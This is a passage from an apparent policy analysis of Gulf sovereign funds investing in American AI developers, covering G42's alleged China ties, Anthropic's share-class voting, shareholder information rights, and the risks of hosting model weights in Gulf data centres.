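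G42 rejected the allegations as "false and defamatory", and Huawei called them "entirely untrue". American officials disagreed among themselves, mostly about whether G42 knew how the Chinese military would use the technology, though a few were more cautious about the intelligence in general. Sevastopulo found no evidence that the transfer would have broken any law.

Six sources make it likely that the intelligence report existed, but not that it was accurate, since all six could be describing the same material. Later retellings have made the claim sound more certain than it is. For example, the think tank FDD (2025) described components meant to improve the missiles' targeting as well as their flight, while Sevastopulo wrote that the exact nature of the technology was unclear.

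Any transfer took place in 2022 or earlier, before G42 pledged to drop Chinese suppliers and before MGX existed. Sevastopulo does not report that the technology was American, or that G42 had obtained it by owning shares in another company. If the claim is true, it shows that G42 was once willing to share useful technology with Huawei, or careless about doing so, but it is not an example of a shareholder leaking an American company's secrets.

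Other signs at the time suggested that the UAE was moving closer to China. In 2021, the Biden administration pressed it to stop work on a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that American officials suspected had a military purpose. Leaked intelligence suggested in 2023 that construction was continuing, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

The CIA then sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 could be trusted with advanced American chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's investigation, the fullest account of the American intelligence response. Intercepted communications had indicated that China wanted to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms, according to Adevărul's *Spionul american care a deschis porțile Emiratelor Arabe către tehnologia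 SUA*. This is the intelligence claim most relevant to the AI developers, but it concerns China's aims and does not show what, if anything, G42 gave China.

Gannon also told the Emiratis what Washington expected of them. G42 agreed to an outside auditor and said it would let the American side inspect its data centres and staff, according to NEWSru.co.il, citing the *WSJ*. Some officials still suspected that G42 was only pretending to cut its ties, and asked Gannon to look into signs of continuing contact with Chinese state companies. He reported that junior employees might be acting on their own, so the contacts did not prove that Xiao had broken his word. That may be right, but it would not much reassure a developer worried about leaks, because a junior employee can pass on a secret without the chief executive's approval.

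### The UAE's position in 2026

The Commerce Department has since done nearly the opposite of what Gallagher asked. Its July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the Emirati AI company G42 and its cloud division, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence. The department also intends to "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE when MGX is involved.

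The decision is weaker evidence of a break with China than it might seem. The department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its investment in the United States and its export controls, but did not mention Huawei or what became of G42's Chinese holdings. Officials may have checked both in private, but the published reasons do not depend on such checks.

The approval is also temporary. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how a company could meet it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to an American owner. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

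MGX also bought a stake in ByteDance's TikTok in January 2026, when the app's American business moved into a new US company, as Senate Banking Democrats noted in their request for hearings. The Trump administration supported the deal as a way of putting TikTok under American ownership, so the stake is weak evidence of MGX's loyalties, and a simple count of "Chinese links" that includes it can mislead.

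### Saudi Arabia

Prosperity7, an Aramco-owned fund, put Saudi state money into Zhipu, a direct Chinese competitor of the American developers. Zhipu is a Beijing company founded in 2019 that trains large language models. Prosperity7 joined a 2024 funding round that valued Zhipu at about $3 billion, becoming the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese generative AI company, according to Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu*. A source close to the fund told the Financial Times that the Saudis wanted to avoid "Silicon Valley dominating this industry", as Saxena reported.

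Prosperity7 paid 213 million yuan, or about $30 million, for shares in Zhipu in a round that closed in November 2024, according to a translation of Zhipu's Hong Kong listing prospectus published by saranormous. Many headlines implied a larger investment by mentioning $400 million, which was the total from all investors. Prosperity7's shares made up about 1.2% of Zhipu just before the listing. They would have been worth around $74 million at the offer price if the fund had kept them all.

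The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, two months after that round closed. The listing restricts what American companies can sell to Zhipu but does not require foreign shareholders to sell their shares. Prosperity7's stake in Rain AI, a US chip company, had already drawn the attention of American reviewers.

Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI was about 100 times what Prosperity7 paid for its Zhipu shares. The Saudi government seems to strongly prefer American AI but want a small position in Chinese AI. The size of the stakes may not matter, though, because a state that owns part of both an American developer and a Chinese one could pass information between them. That would require Humain to share what it knows with Aramco's fund, and there is no public evidence that it has.

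Less is known about the Chinese ties of PIF and Humain. Krishnamoorthi's phrase "deep ties to Beijing" fits G42's long record better than Humain's much shorter one. The Saudi state has wider economic links with China. It signed a currency swap worth about $7 billion in November 2023, Aramco has invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and the kingdom has tried to attract Chinese technology companies. A large oil exporter would probably have most of these links whatever its plans for AI.

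A former senior American official told Middle East Eye anonymously that the Saudis "might be a little better" than the UAE on loyalty to the United States. This is only one person's opinion, but it is the opposite of the ranking that Anthropic's founders seem to have used in the FTX sale. The founders' choice is hard to defend based on the public evidence about China alone.

### Qatar

The case against Qatar is the weakest of the three. During the Biden administration, CFIUS scrutinised funds from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE over what officials saw as close ties to China, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives. That account does not identify a Chinese partner or holding of QIA's that caused concern. None of the accusations against G42 involves QIA, and it does not share a chairman with a company that has G42's history.

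QIA is a large global investor, so it probably owns something in China. But ordinary shares in Chinese companies would not make it a likely channel for American AI secrets. Critics would need to show ties more like G42's, such as a technology partnership with a Chinese AI company or an executive who works with both sides.

### How a tie could become a leak

A shareholding in an American developer can benefit China only if several things happen in sequence. The table sets out these steps for MGX, the investor for which the evidence is strongest.

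| What has to happen | Evidence |
|---|---|
| MGX learns something sensitive from a developer | Depends on the rights and contacts that come with its shares |
| The information reaches someone who deals with Chinese companies | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, and Xiao is a director of MGX and runs G42. No known case of sharing |
| That person or company has a working link to China | Well documented until 2023. Officials suspected continuing contacts after that |
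| The information crosses to China, by choice or through spying | Disputed intelligence from 2022 about other technology, and reports that China hoped to use G42 this way |
| The recipient can make use of it | Likely for Huawei or a Chinese AI developer, depending on what leaks |

Most of the public argument is about the link between G42 and China, which has the best evidence. Much less is known about whether MGX learns anything worth passing on from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have to happen before any leak through it. A proven tie between G42 and Huawei therefore makes a leak more plausible but does not show that one is likely.

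The risk also depends on the type of tie. Owning ByteDance shares might give G42 some information about ByteDance, but not the reverse. The main danger of the shareholding is that China could threaten the investment to get a favour. Abu Dhabi would have little reason to give in, since it has about $100 million in ByteDance and roughly $25 billion in Anthropic. A supplier such as Huawei is a greater risk because its equipment may carry the customer's data and its engineers may need access to the customer's systems.

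Secrets could reach China through a deliberate leak or through espionage, and the two call for different precautions. Sheikh Tahnoon has a strong reason not to give China an American developer's secrets, because MGX could lose access to future deals and G42 could lose access to chips. That risk would not stop a Chinese spy from breaking into MGX's computers or recruiting one of its employees without his knowledge. American officials have warned that the presence of Chinese companies in the UAE could expose US firms to espionage, the Washington Institute reported. The Emirati telecoms company Etisalat, for example, hired Huawei to build 5G towers in 2019, and the country has signed more deals with Huawei since.

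Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has asked how the administration will weigh the benefits of Gulf investment against "indirect technology leakage to China". Neither a pledge of loyalty nor a sale of Chinese shares addresses indirect leakage. Better security at the investor would help, and so would sharing less technology with it.

### Why a divestment promise is hard to check

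Suppose G42 owns $100 million of ByteDance shares and sells them to Lunate at that price. An auditor who examines G42 will find $100 million in cash and no Chinese shares, and can truthfully report that G42 has divested. But Royal Group, which is above both companies in the ownership chain, still has almost the same interest in ByteDance, now through Lunate. The auditor would discover this only by also examining Lunate or Royal Group, which an agreement with G42 alone would not entitle them to do.

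A partnership with a Chinese laboratory could pass to a sister company in the same way, along with the employees who manage it. The size of Sheikh Tahnoon's network makes this unusually easy. In 2024 Bloomberg listed G42, Lunate, International Holding Company and two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, ADIA and ADQ, among the entities under his control.

Sheikh Tahnoon's control of these companies has one advantage for Washington. He can order all of them to leave China, so American officials do not have to persuade the head of each one separately, and they know whom to blame if the companies stay. The removal of the Huawei equipment suggests that he will act when he wants something in return. But he could also quietly reverse the order once he had what he wanted.

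When American intelligence found suspicious links to Chinese state companies, Gannon hinted at the problem to Emirati leaders so that they could fix it before it caused a diplomatic dispute. This probably removed some risks, but it also showed G42 which links the United States could detect. Even if G42 ended every contact it heard about, it may have kept others, which makes the evidence of its cooperation harder to interpret. Critics in the Biden administration thought Gannon had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped Washington overlook signs of G42's remaining Chinese ties.

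Outsiders could verify a promise to cut ties with China only if it covered every company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls. The promise would also have to list the Chinese holdings to be sold and the partnerships to be ended, require that the holdings go to a buyer with no connection to him, and give an auditor access to Royal Group's accounts. Turning G42 into an American company would achieve only part of this. Its new owners could let outsiders inspect its accounts, but Sheikh Tahnoon would still chair MGX, and Lunate would keep any Chinese shares it holds.

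## What a minority shareholder can learn or influence

MGX could leak only what it learns, and owning shares in a developer doesn't give it access to the model weights, the developer's most valuable secret. The weights are files on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and a 2% stake gives a fund no more right to copy them than a member of the public has. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some corporate records, such as board minutes and annual accounts, if they have a proper reason connected with their investment, but those records don't include model weights.

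A minority shareholder may learn about a developer's finances, its plans for new models or how it protects its systems. It might also gain some say in the company's decisions. How much information and influence it gets depends on its votes, its contracts with the company and its relationships with the people who run it.

### Votes and board seats

A board seat would give a minority shareholder the most information. Directors receive confidential reports on finances, new models and security breaches, and can question executives about them. A big shareholder can often elect its own candidate to the board, but no Gulf investor has enough votes to do that at any of the three developers.

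Anthropic has five classes of shares, which it describes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects a majority of the board |
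| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |

Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public mission, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. They elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' Class F share decides the election of the other three and most other shareholder votes. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

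Suppose an investor owns 2% of the Class A shares. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the investor has 2% of that, or just under 1%. This assumes that every Class A holder votes and that no class other than A and F takes part. If only 60% of the other Class A shares voted, the investor's share of the votes cast would rise to about 1.2%, but the founders' share would rise to 62%.

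MGX probably has slightly more votes than this. Its estimated stake is 1.2% to 1.7% of Anthropic's fully diluted total of about 18 billion shares, or 217 million to 308 million shares. That total includes employee options and other unissued shares, which carry no votes. Many of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding are nonvoting Class N. Each founder has about 240 million shares after the listing, or 3.2% of Class A, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*, which implies roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares. If MGX's shares are all Class A, it has 2.9% to 4.1% of that class and 1.4% to 2% of the general vote. Each founder's ordinary shares carry 1.6% of the general vote, so MGX would have about as many votes as a founder if there were no Class F shares.

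The founders' block has two weaknesses. If the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Class A holders would then decide the matter, and MGX's weight would double. This should be rare, because seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless one of them abstains or leaves. The block also ends if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F share without paying for it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. MGX could then help elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the majority.

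The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that Anthropic added the founders' Class F shares after the first draft, which gave control to the trust alone. Under that first draft, a fund with 3% or 4% of Class A might have influenced a close vote.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX more simply, through his votes. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts his share of them after its listing at about 82.4%. Most of this comes from his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. He also has enough votes to choose the remaining directors. Nobody can remove him as chief executive or chairman without the approval of most Class B shares, and he owns 93.6% of them, the Miami Herald reports.

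Humain owns about 0.23% of SpaceX. If its shares are Class A, they carry only about 0.05% of the votes, because each Class B share carries far more votes. SpaceX lets shareholders submit a proposal if they own $1 million of stock or 3% of the company, according to New Space Economy (2026). With its $4 billion holding, Humain could therefore put a proposal to a shareholder vote, but Musk would decide the result.

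OpenAI's outside investors cannot elect directors either, so MGX could not elect one even with a stake of several percent. Since the company reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the operating company and can remove them.

Investor groups dislike such arrangements. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) wrote to SpaceX in June to defend one share, one vote, arguing that it keeps a board accountable to all shareholders. But unequal voting rights also limit the votes a foreign government gets for its money. If SpaceX had given every share one vote, Humain would have four or five times as much voting power, though still only 0.23%.

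Concentrated control also makes personal influence more valuable, because a Gulf fund that can't outvote the people in control can still try to persuade them. A government that wants SpaceX to do something has to persuade only Musk. At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders direct the Class F share. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees acting together can even overrule the trust.

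### What investors learn in private

Some investors without a board seat appoint an observer, who attends board meetings and receives the papers but can't vote. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest outside investor, had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024. An observer can learn almost as much as a director, so an investor's voting power is a poor guide to how much it knows. Companies usually reserve the right to exclude the observer or withhold papers when the board discusses trade secrets, but this protects the secrets only if the company remembers to use that right.

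Information rights are more common. Under these clauses, a private company promises its larger investors regular accounts and often a budget. An investor who sees a large increase in an AI developer's computing budget could estimate when the company will train its next model and how big that model will be. A rival could not learn from the budget how to build the model. Standard venture capital contracts let the company withhold trade secrets and refuse to give information to competitors. MGX, as an investment firm, might not count as a competitor under a narrow definition. But it shares a chairman with G42, so a careful developer would extend the definition to sister companies and forbid MGX to pass anything on to them.

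Investors can learn the most technical detail during due diligence, when they check the company's claims before buying. They may read customer and supplier contracts, interview researchers and watch a demonstration of an unreleased model. An investor that decides not to buy still has this information. The usual safeguard is a nondisclosure agreement, which lets the developer sue if it discovers a breach. This deters investors from leaking documents, but much less from passing on a remark in conversation, which is nearly impossible to trace.

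Security is the hardest subject to handle in due diligence. An investor about to spend $1 billion has good reason to ask whether someone could steal the model weights, since a theft might destroy much of the company's value. But a full answer would describe the developer's defences, which would help a thief. Instead, the developer can hire an outside specialist to test its security and give investors only the conclusion. Similarly, it can let investors check technical claims by trying a model, without showing them how it was trained.

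What MGX's staff learn may also reach its directors. One of them is Peng Xiao, who runs G42, an AI company with a long history of Chinese partnerships. Unless MGX withholds the relevant papers from him, he could read its analysts' assessment of Anthropic.

Commercial rivalry gives the developers some protection. MGX has backed all three, so each has to consider that anything it tells MGX might reach the other two. Even a developer that does not worry about Abu Dhabi's intelligence services has a business reason to tell MGX as little as it can.

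### Money and commercial deals

An investor can also gain influence because the developer hopes for more of its money, which worried Amodei in 2025. That influence depends on how badly the company needs the next investment. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026, according to The Tech Portal, nearly as much as it had ever raised. A threat by MGX to stop investing would have had little force that day. OpenAI is more exposed because it is losing money and has no listed shares to sell.

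Business contracts can give a shareholder much more influence than its shares do. Anthropic earned about 48% of its revenue through online marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, International Business Times reports. Those partners also sell competing models. Google agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes and Broadcom, a chip designer, agreed to buy $42 billion while regulators were reviewing Anthropic's prospectus, according to The Legal 500. Strategic partners can't vote their Class N shares, but they still have leverage as suppliers and sales channels. If one of them delayed a shipment of chips or stopped offering Claude, it would hurt Anthropic's business immediately.

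Such contracts can also give suppliers technical access. A cloud company that runs a developer's models has the weights on its own machines, usually encrypted and behind controls that the developer helps to set. It would have this access even if it owned no shares. A Gulf investor would have similar access if it or a sister company ran data centres for a developer, which would create a much greater security risk than a stake of 1% or 2%.

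Investment and business deals are hardest to assess when a company negotiates them together. A fund might pay a high price for shares on the understanding that a sister company will get a large discount or early access to new models. The share purchase would look purely financial, and the favour would appear only in a separate contract. Boards can guard against this by having different people negotiate the two deals and by comparing the business terms with those other customers receive.

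### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic and SpaceX now have to publish much of what their private investors once learned in confidence. For example, Anthropic's prospectus lists revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Investors' contractual rights to information usually end when a company lists. American securities rules also bar listed companies from sharing important unpublished information with selected shareholders, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential.

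This rule exists to make trading fair, so it covers information that would matter to someone buying or selling the shares. A method for training models more cheaply might be covered. A detail about how Anthropic stores its weights might not affect the share price, but a foreign intelligence service would want it. Keeping such details secret depends more on the company's own discipline than on its being publicly listed.

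Insider trading law gives an ordinary fund another reason not to ask for private information. A shareholder that knows something important and unpublished cannot legally trade until the information becomes public. MGX has discussed selling some of its investments to return cash to its own investors, and private briefings could interfere with those sales. The trading restriction would not discourage a government that valued the information more than the profit.

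MGX cannot yet sell most of its Anthropic shares. The Tech Portal reports that holders of more than 0.5% agreed not to sell some of their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, and MGX's estimated stake is above that threshold. MGX can freely trade any shares it bought in the listing itself, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which also estimates that existing holders could sell up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days. MGX's entire holding is less than a fifth of that number, so even a sudden sale would probably not lower the price for long. A sale would not take cash out of Anthropic either, because the buyers would pay MGX.

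A shareholder must also identify itself publicly once it owns more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares, and must explain its plans if it wants to influence how the company is run. For Anthropic, 5% of Class A is about 375 million shares, worth $36 billion at the first day's closing price. MGX is probably below that level and would have to spend at least $6.5 billion more to reach it. A government building up a large position would have to disclose it, but the Gulf investors' current stakes are too small for the rule to apply.

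Listings make companies less dependent on any one investor, even when Gulf funds buy heavily. Saudi Arabia's PIF and Kuwait's sovereign fund each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares in SpaceX's listing, and QIA was likely to make a large commitment too, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). Investors often receive fewer shares than they order, but even if PIF and the Kuwaiti fund had each bought $5 billion, together they would have supplied 13% of the $75 billion SpaceX raised, on the same terms as everyone else.

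### Access through personal contacts

The closest documented case of an investor being offered special access to one of these companies involves China. Iqbaljit Kahlon, who runs the American firm Tomales Bay Capital, bought SpaceX shares while the company was private and sold interests in them to other investors. While pitching to a potential investor in China in 2021, he promised quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, "visits to SpaceX, and the opportunities to interview with Space X's CFO", according to meeting minutes that ProPublica quoted in June 2026. The minutes do not show that the visits or interviews took place. A lawyer for the firm said Tomales Bay had given its investors only financial reports on its own funds and no sensitive information about SpaceX.

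The investors ProPublica found in Kahlon's records with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia had each put in between $800,000 and $40 million. If a middleman could credibly offer someone investing such a small sum a meeting with SpaceX's finance chief, access depends more on whom an investor knows than on how much it owns. MGX's stake in Anthropic is hundreds of times larger, and Anthropic would find it hard to refuse if MGX's chairman asked for a meeting.

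One of Kahlon's investors, David Su, had co-founded a Beijing firm that backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that such a conflict could be a security concern if the investor could pass information to those competitors. Su's firm said he had received no nonpublic information about SpaceX. The Saudi state has a similar conflict through Humain and the Aramco fund that backed Zhipu.

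Kahlon's records also show money linked to Qatar. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office there, put about $48 million into his funds between 2017 and 2020. Kahlon told SpaceX's finance chief in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the records do not show whether it was investing for the family in these deals. In 2021, while seeking backers for another SpaceX deal, he texted a Bracket employee that the firm's co-founder could "talk to big guy", though it is unclear whom he meant. In that exchange Kahlon was a middleman asking for Gulf money, and there is no sign that Bracket asked for SpaceX's secrets in return.

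The congressional letters about G42 and World Liberty Financial concern Chinese partners, diverted technology and political favours. They do not describe a Gulf shareholder asking an AI developer for confidential research or a change of policy. This is weak evidence that no shareholder has done so, because a fund would make such a request in private and both sides would want to keep it quiet. ProPublica learned of Kahlon's dealings only because of a lawsuit in Delaware, and it had to go to court to unseal his list of investors. SpaceX now sends disputes with its shareholders to arbitration, where the records are usually private, so the public may learn even less in future.

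A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against large concessions than against small ones. If Anthropic had given MGX a board observer or let MGX's engineers study a model, many employees would have known, and at least one might have objected. Amodei's memo about Gulf money reached WIRED the same month he wrote it. A dinner conversation between a founder and Sheikh Tahnoon would leave no similar trail of witnesses or documents.

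## Whether taking the money leads to building data centres in the Gulf

Hosting a developer's computers would bring a Gulf state much closer to the model weights than owning shares does, because the computers need a copy of the weights to run the model and shareholders don't receive one. If Gulf investment leads developers to build data centres in the Gulf, even a passive stake could result in the weights being stored on the shareholder's territory.

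### The risk of running models abroad

To answer a question, a data centre loads the model's weights from storage into the memory of its chips, which use them to calculate the reply. The developer can encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, but the chips have to decrypt them before using them. Some newer chips keep data encrypted everywhere outside the processor, which makes theft harder, but someone who can open the machines still has more ways to reach the weights than a hacker abroad.

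Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against building in the Gulf in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to decide military power within years, so he wanted the largest computing clusters to be in the United States or close democratic allies. He warned that a Gulf dictatorship hosting one could steal the weights, pass them to China, or seize the chips for its own use. He thought even the unspoken threat of this would give the host leverage, and compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Amodei took a similar position on location a year later, ruling out Gulf data centres while seeking Gulf money.

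Seizure is the most dramatic of these dangers but perhaps not the greatest. A government can send soldiers into any building on its territory, whatever the American licence for the chips requires. But if the developer keeps the decryption keys in the United States, it can withhold them, and the soldiers could not read the stored weights. The government would still have the chips and could run other models on them until they failed or became obsolete. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, have been allowed to import advanced chips without a licence since July 2026, which gives the UAE less reason to seize them.

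Espionage is more worrying because a thief needs only one copy and may leave no trace. The host government also has power over the site's staff. Engineers living in Abu Dhabi depend on it for visas and answer to its courts, so they would find it harder than colleagues in California to refuse its security services.

Supporters reply that American companies can operate the data centres and that Washington can set security rules as a condition of supplying the chips. Soliman (2026) adds in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that the United States needs more total computing power than China and can get it faster by building with partners overseas. He also asks Washington to publish its security requirements, including those for guarding sites and preventing leaks. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge whether the rules would stop a determined host government.

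The danger also depends on which models run there. A developer could serve Gulf customers with older or smaller models and keep the weights of its best models at home. It could also avoid training new models in the region, since a training site needs the developer's training code as well as the weights. But Abu Dhabi wants more than old models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has promised that the city's main new data centre will connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

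### Stargate in the United States

OpenAI uses the name Stargate for both the American venture that MGX invested in and the data centre in Abu Dhabi, so the two are easy to confuse. The American venture came first, in January 2025, when OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced a company that would invest $100 billion in American computing for OpenAI, and another $400 billion over four years. The partners planned to borrow part of the first $100 billion, and SoftBank was responsible for raising the debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

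MGX's planned share was small. Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each contribute $19 billion, while Oracle and MGX would contribute $7 billion between them. If Oracle and MGX split that equally, MGX would contribute $3.5 billion, which is 3.5% of the first $100 billion and 0.7% of the full $500 billion. The amount MGX has paid is not public.

The joint company's founders had said it would build data centres, but more than a year after the announcement it had no staff and was not developing any, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not finance a company with such heavy losses.

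OpenAI instead made separate deals with individual suppliers. Oracle agreed to provide 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity under a contract worth an estimated $300 billion over five years. (The industry measures data centres by the power they can use, and a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) SoftBank's energy subsidiary agreed to develop and own the buildings at a site in Milam County, Texas, while OpenAI controls the design and signs a long lease. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a much larger campus, of 10 gigawatts, from the same subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

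The main site in operation is at Abilene, Texas. By March 2026, two of its eight buildings were running and the other six were due by mid-year, for a total of about 1.2 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the site towards 2 gigawatts. Power for the extension would have arrived about a year later, by which time its planned chips would have been a generation old.

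Abilene is weak evidence of what MGX's money achieved, because OpenAI has extended the Stargate name to nearly all its work on chips and data centres. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that this included projects launched months before the venture existed. By April 2026 OpenAI said it had secured more than 8 gigawatts, but a source told the Financial Times that they no longer knew what "Stargate" meant, according to Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026).

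The company that MGX helped to found did little, and contracts between OpenAI and its suppliers replaced it. MGX may have invested in some of the sites by other routes. Its clearest contribution to OpenAI's American computing is probably the cash it paid for OpenAI shares, which OpenAI can spend on leases.

### Stargate UAE

In Abu Dhabi the roles are almost reversed. The Emirati company G42 funds the Stargate UAE data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Having American companies run the site should keep G42's staff away from the model weights. But G42, whose past work with Huawei alarmed Washington, would still have a large say over the site and its power supply.

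Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. It is the first part of the UAE-US AI Campus, which could reach 5 gigawatts, but the rest is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first 200 megawatts were due to open by the end of 2026. An executive at a state-owned AI company said work on the site "never stopped" during the war with Iran, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. In late October, however, The National reported that progress was unclear. There is no public confirmation that any of the site is running.

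Electricity will limit how fast the campus can grow. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which all its data centres used about 3. Each gigawatt of the campus would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly, and the full 5 gigawatts would use 44, a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption. The UAE is building a gas plant to supply data centres and a solar and battery project, each of about 1 gigawatt. Even if all their power went to the campus, they would supply less than half of what it needs at full size.

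The UAE also has to invest in the United States in return for the chips. According to NDTV, it must match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar. In May 2025, the White House had described a different requirement, under which the UAE would fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. The two requirements could lead to different amounts of investment, because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre.

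Suppose the UAE imports 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth roughly $1 billion. The dollar test would require $1 billion of American investment. The capacity test would require an American data centre of the same size as the one housing the chips. Soliman estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre holds about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts. At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion a gigawatt, the American data centre would cost $2.1 billion, about twice what the dollar test requires. For the full 5-gigawatt campus, the dollar test would require about $71 billion and the capacity test $150 billion.

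Neither test ensures that the money is new. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres as part of the bargain. But MGX had already joined the venture four months earlier. If Washington counts MGX's original commitment, the UAE will get credit for an investment it had already planned.

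Under this agreement, each shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi creates an obligation to invest in America. Building in the Gulf therefore leads to American investment, whereas critics fear that developers who accept Gulf investment will have to build in the Gulf. Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce Department officials have considered requiring large chip buyers in other countries to invest in American AI infrastructure too.

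### Humain and xAI

Saudi Arabia's closest equivalent is a 500-megawatt data centre that Humain and xAI plan to develop together. They announced it in November 2025, and Humain disclosed its $3 billion investment in xAI the following February, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Because the data centre was announced first, it is unlikely that xAI agreed to build it only because it already had a Saudi shareholder. They may have discussed both deals together, or xAI may have agreed to the data centre partly in the hope of an investment. There is no public evidence that either deal was a condition of the other.

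The project needs many more chips than Humain was allowed to buy when the project was announced. The Vera Rubin systems that Humain plans to install in 2027 use about 300 chips per megawatt, and Soliman estimates that the current generation uses 500. The data centre would therefore need between 150,000 and 250,000 chips. Washington authorised 35,000 for Humain that month, enough for at most a quarter of the site.

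Humain's more recent plans are smaller and mostly involve other customers. In October 2026 it agreed with Nvidia to install up to 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client from June 2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the client is xAI, those 50 megawatts would be a tenth of the promised capacity. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a site in Neom, starting in late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain wants paying tenants before it builds, partly to attract outside finance and rely less on its shareholders.

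Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on November 1, 2026, leaving PIF with 51%. Aramco's venture fund had earlier invested in Zhipu, a Chinese competitor of xAI. Unless the fund has sold those shares, Aramco now has a stake in both Zhipu and the company that would host xAI's computers. xAI therefore has more reason to restrict what Humain's owners can learn from the site.

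### Permission to buy the chips

American export controls have limited Gulf data centres more than a shortage of money has. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the region since 2023, for fear that the chips would reach China. In May 2025 the Trump administration reached an agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of these chips a year. The United States granted the first licences that October, for American companies' projects in the UAE.

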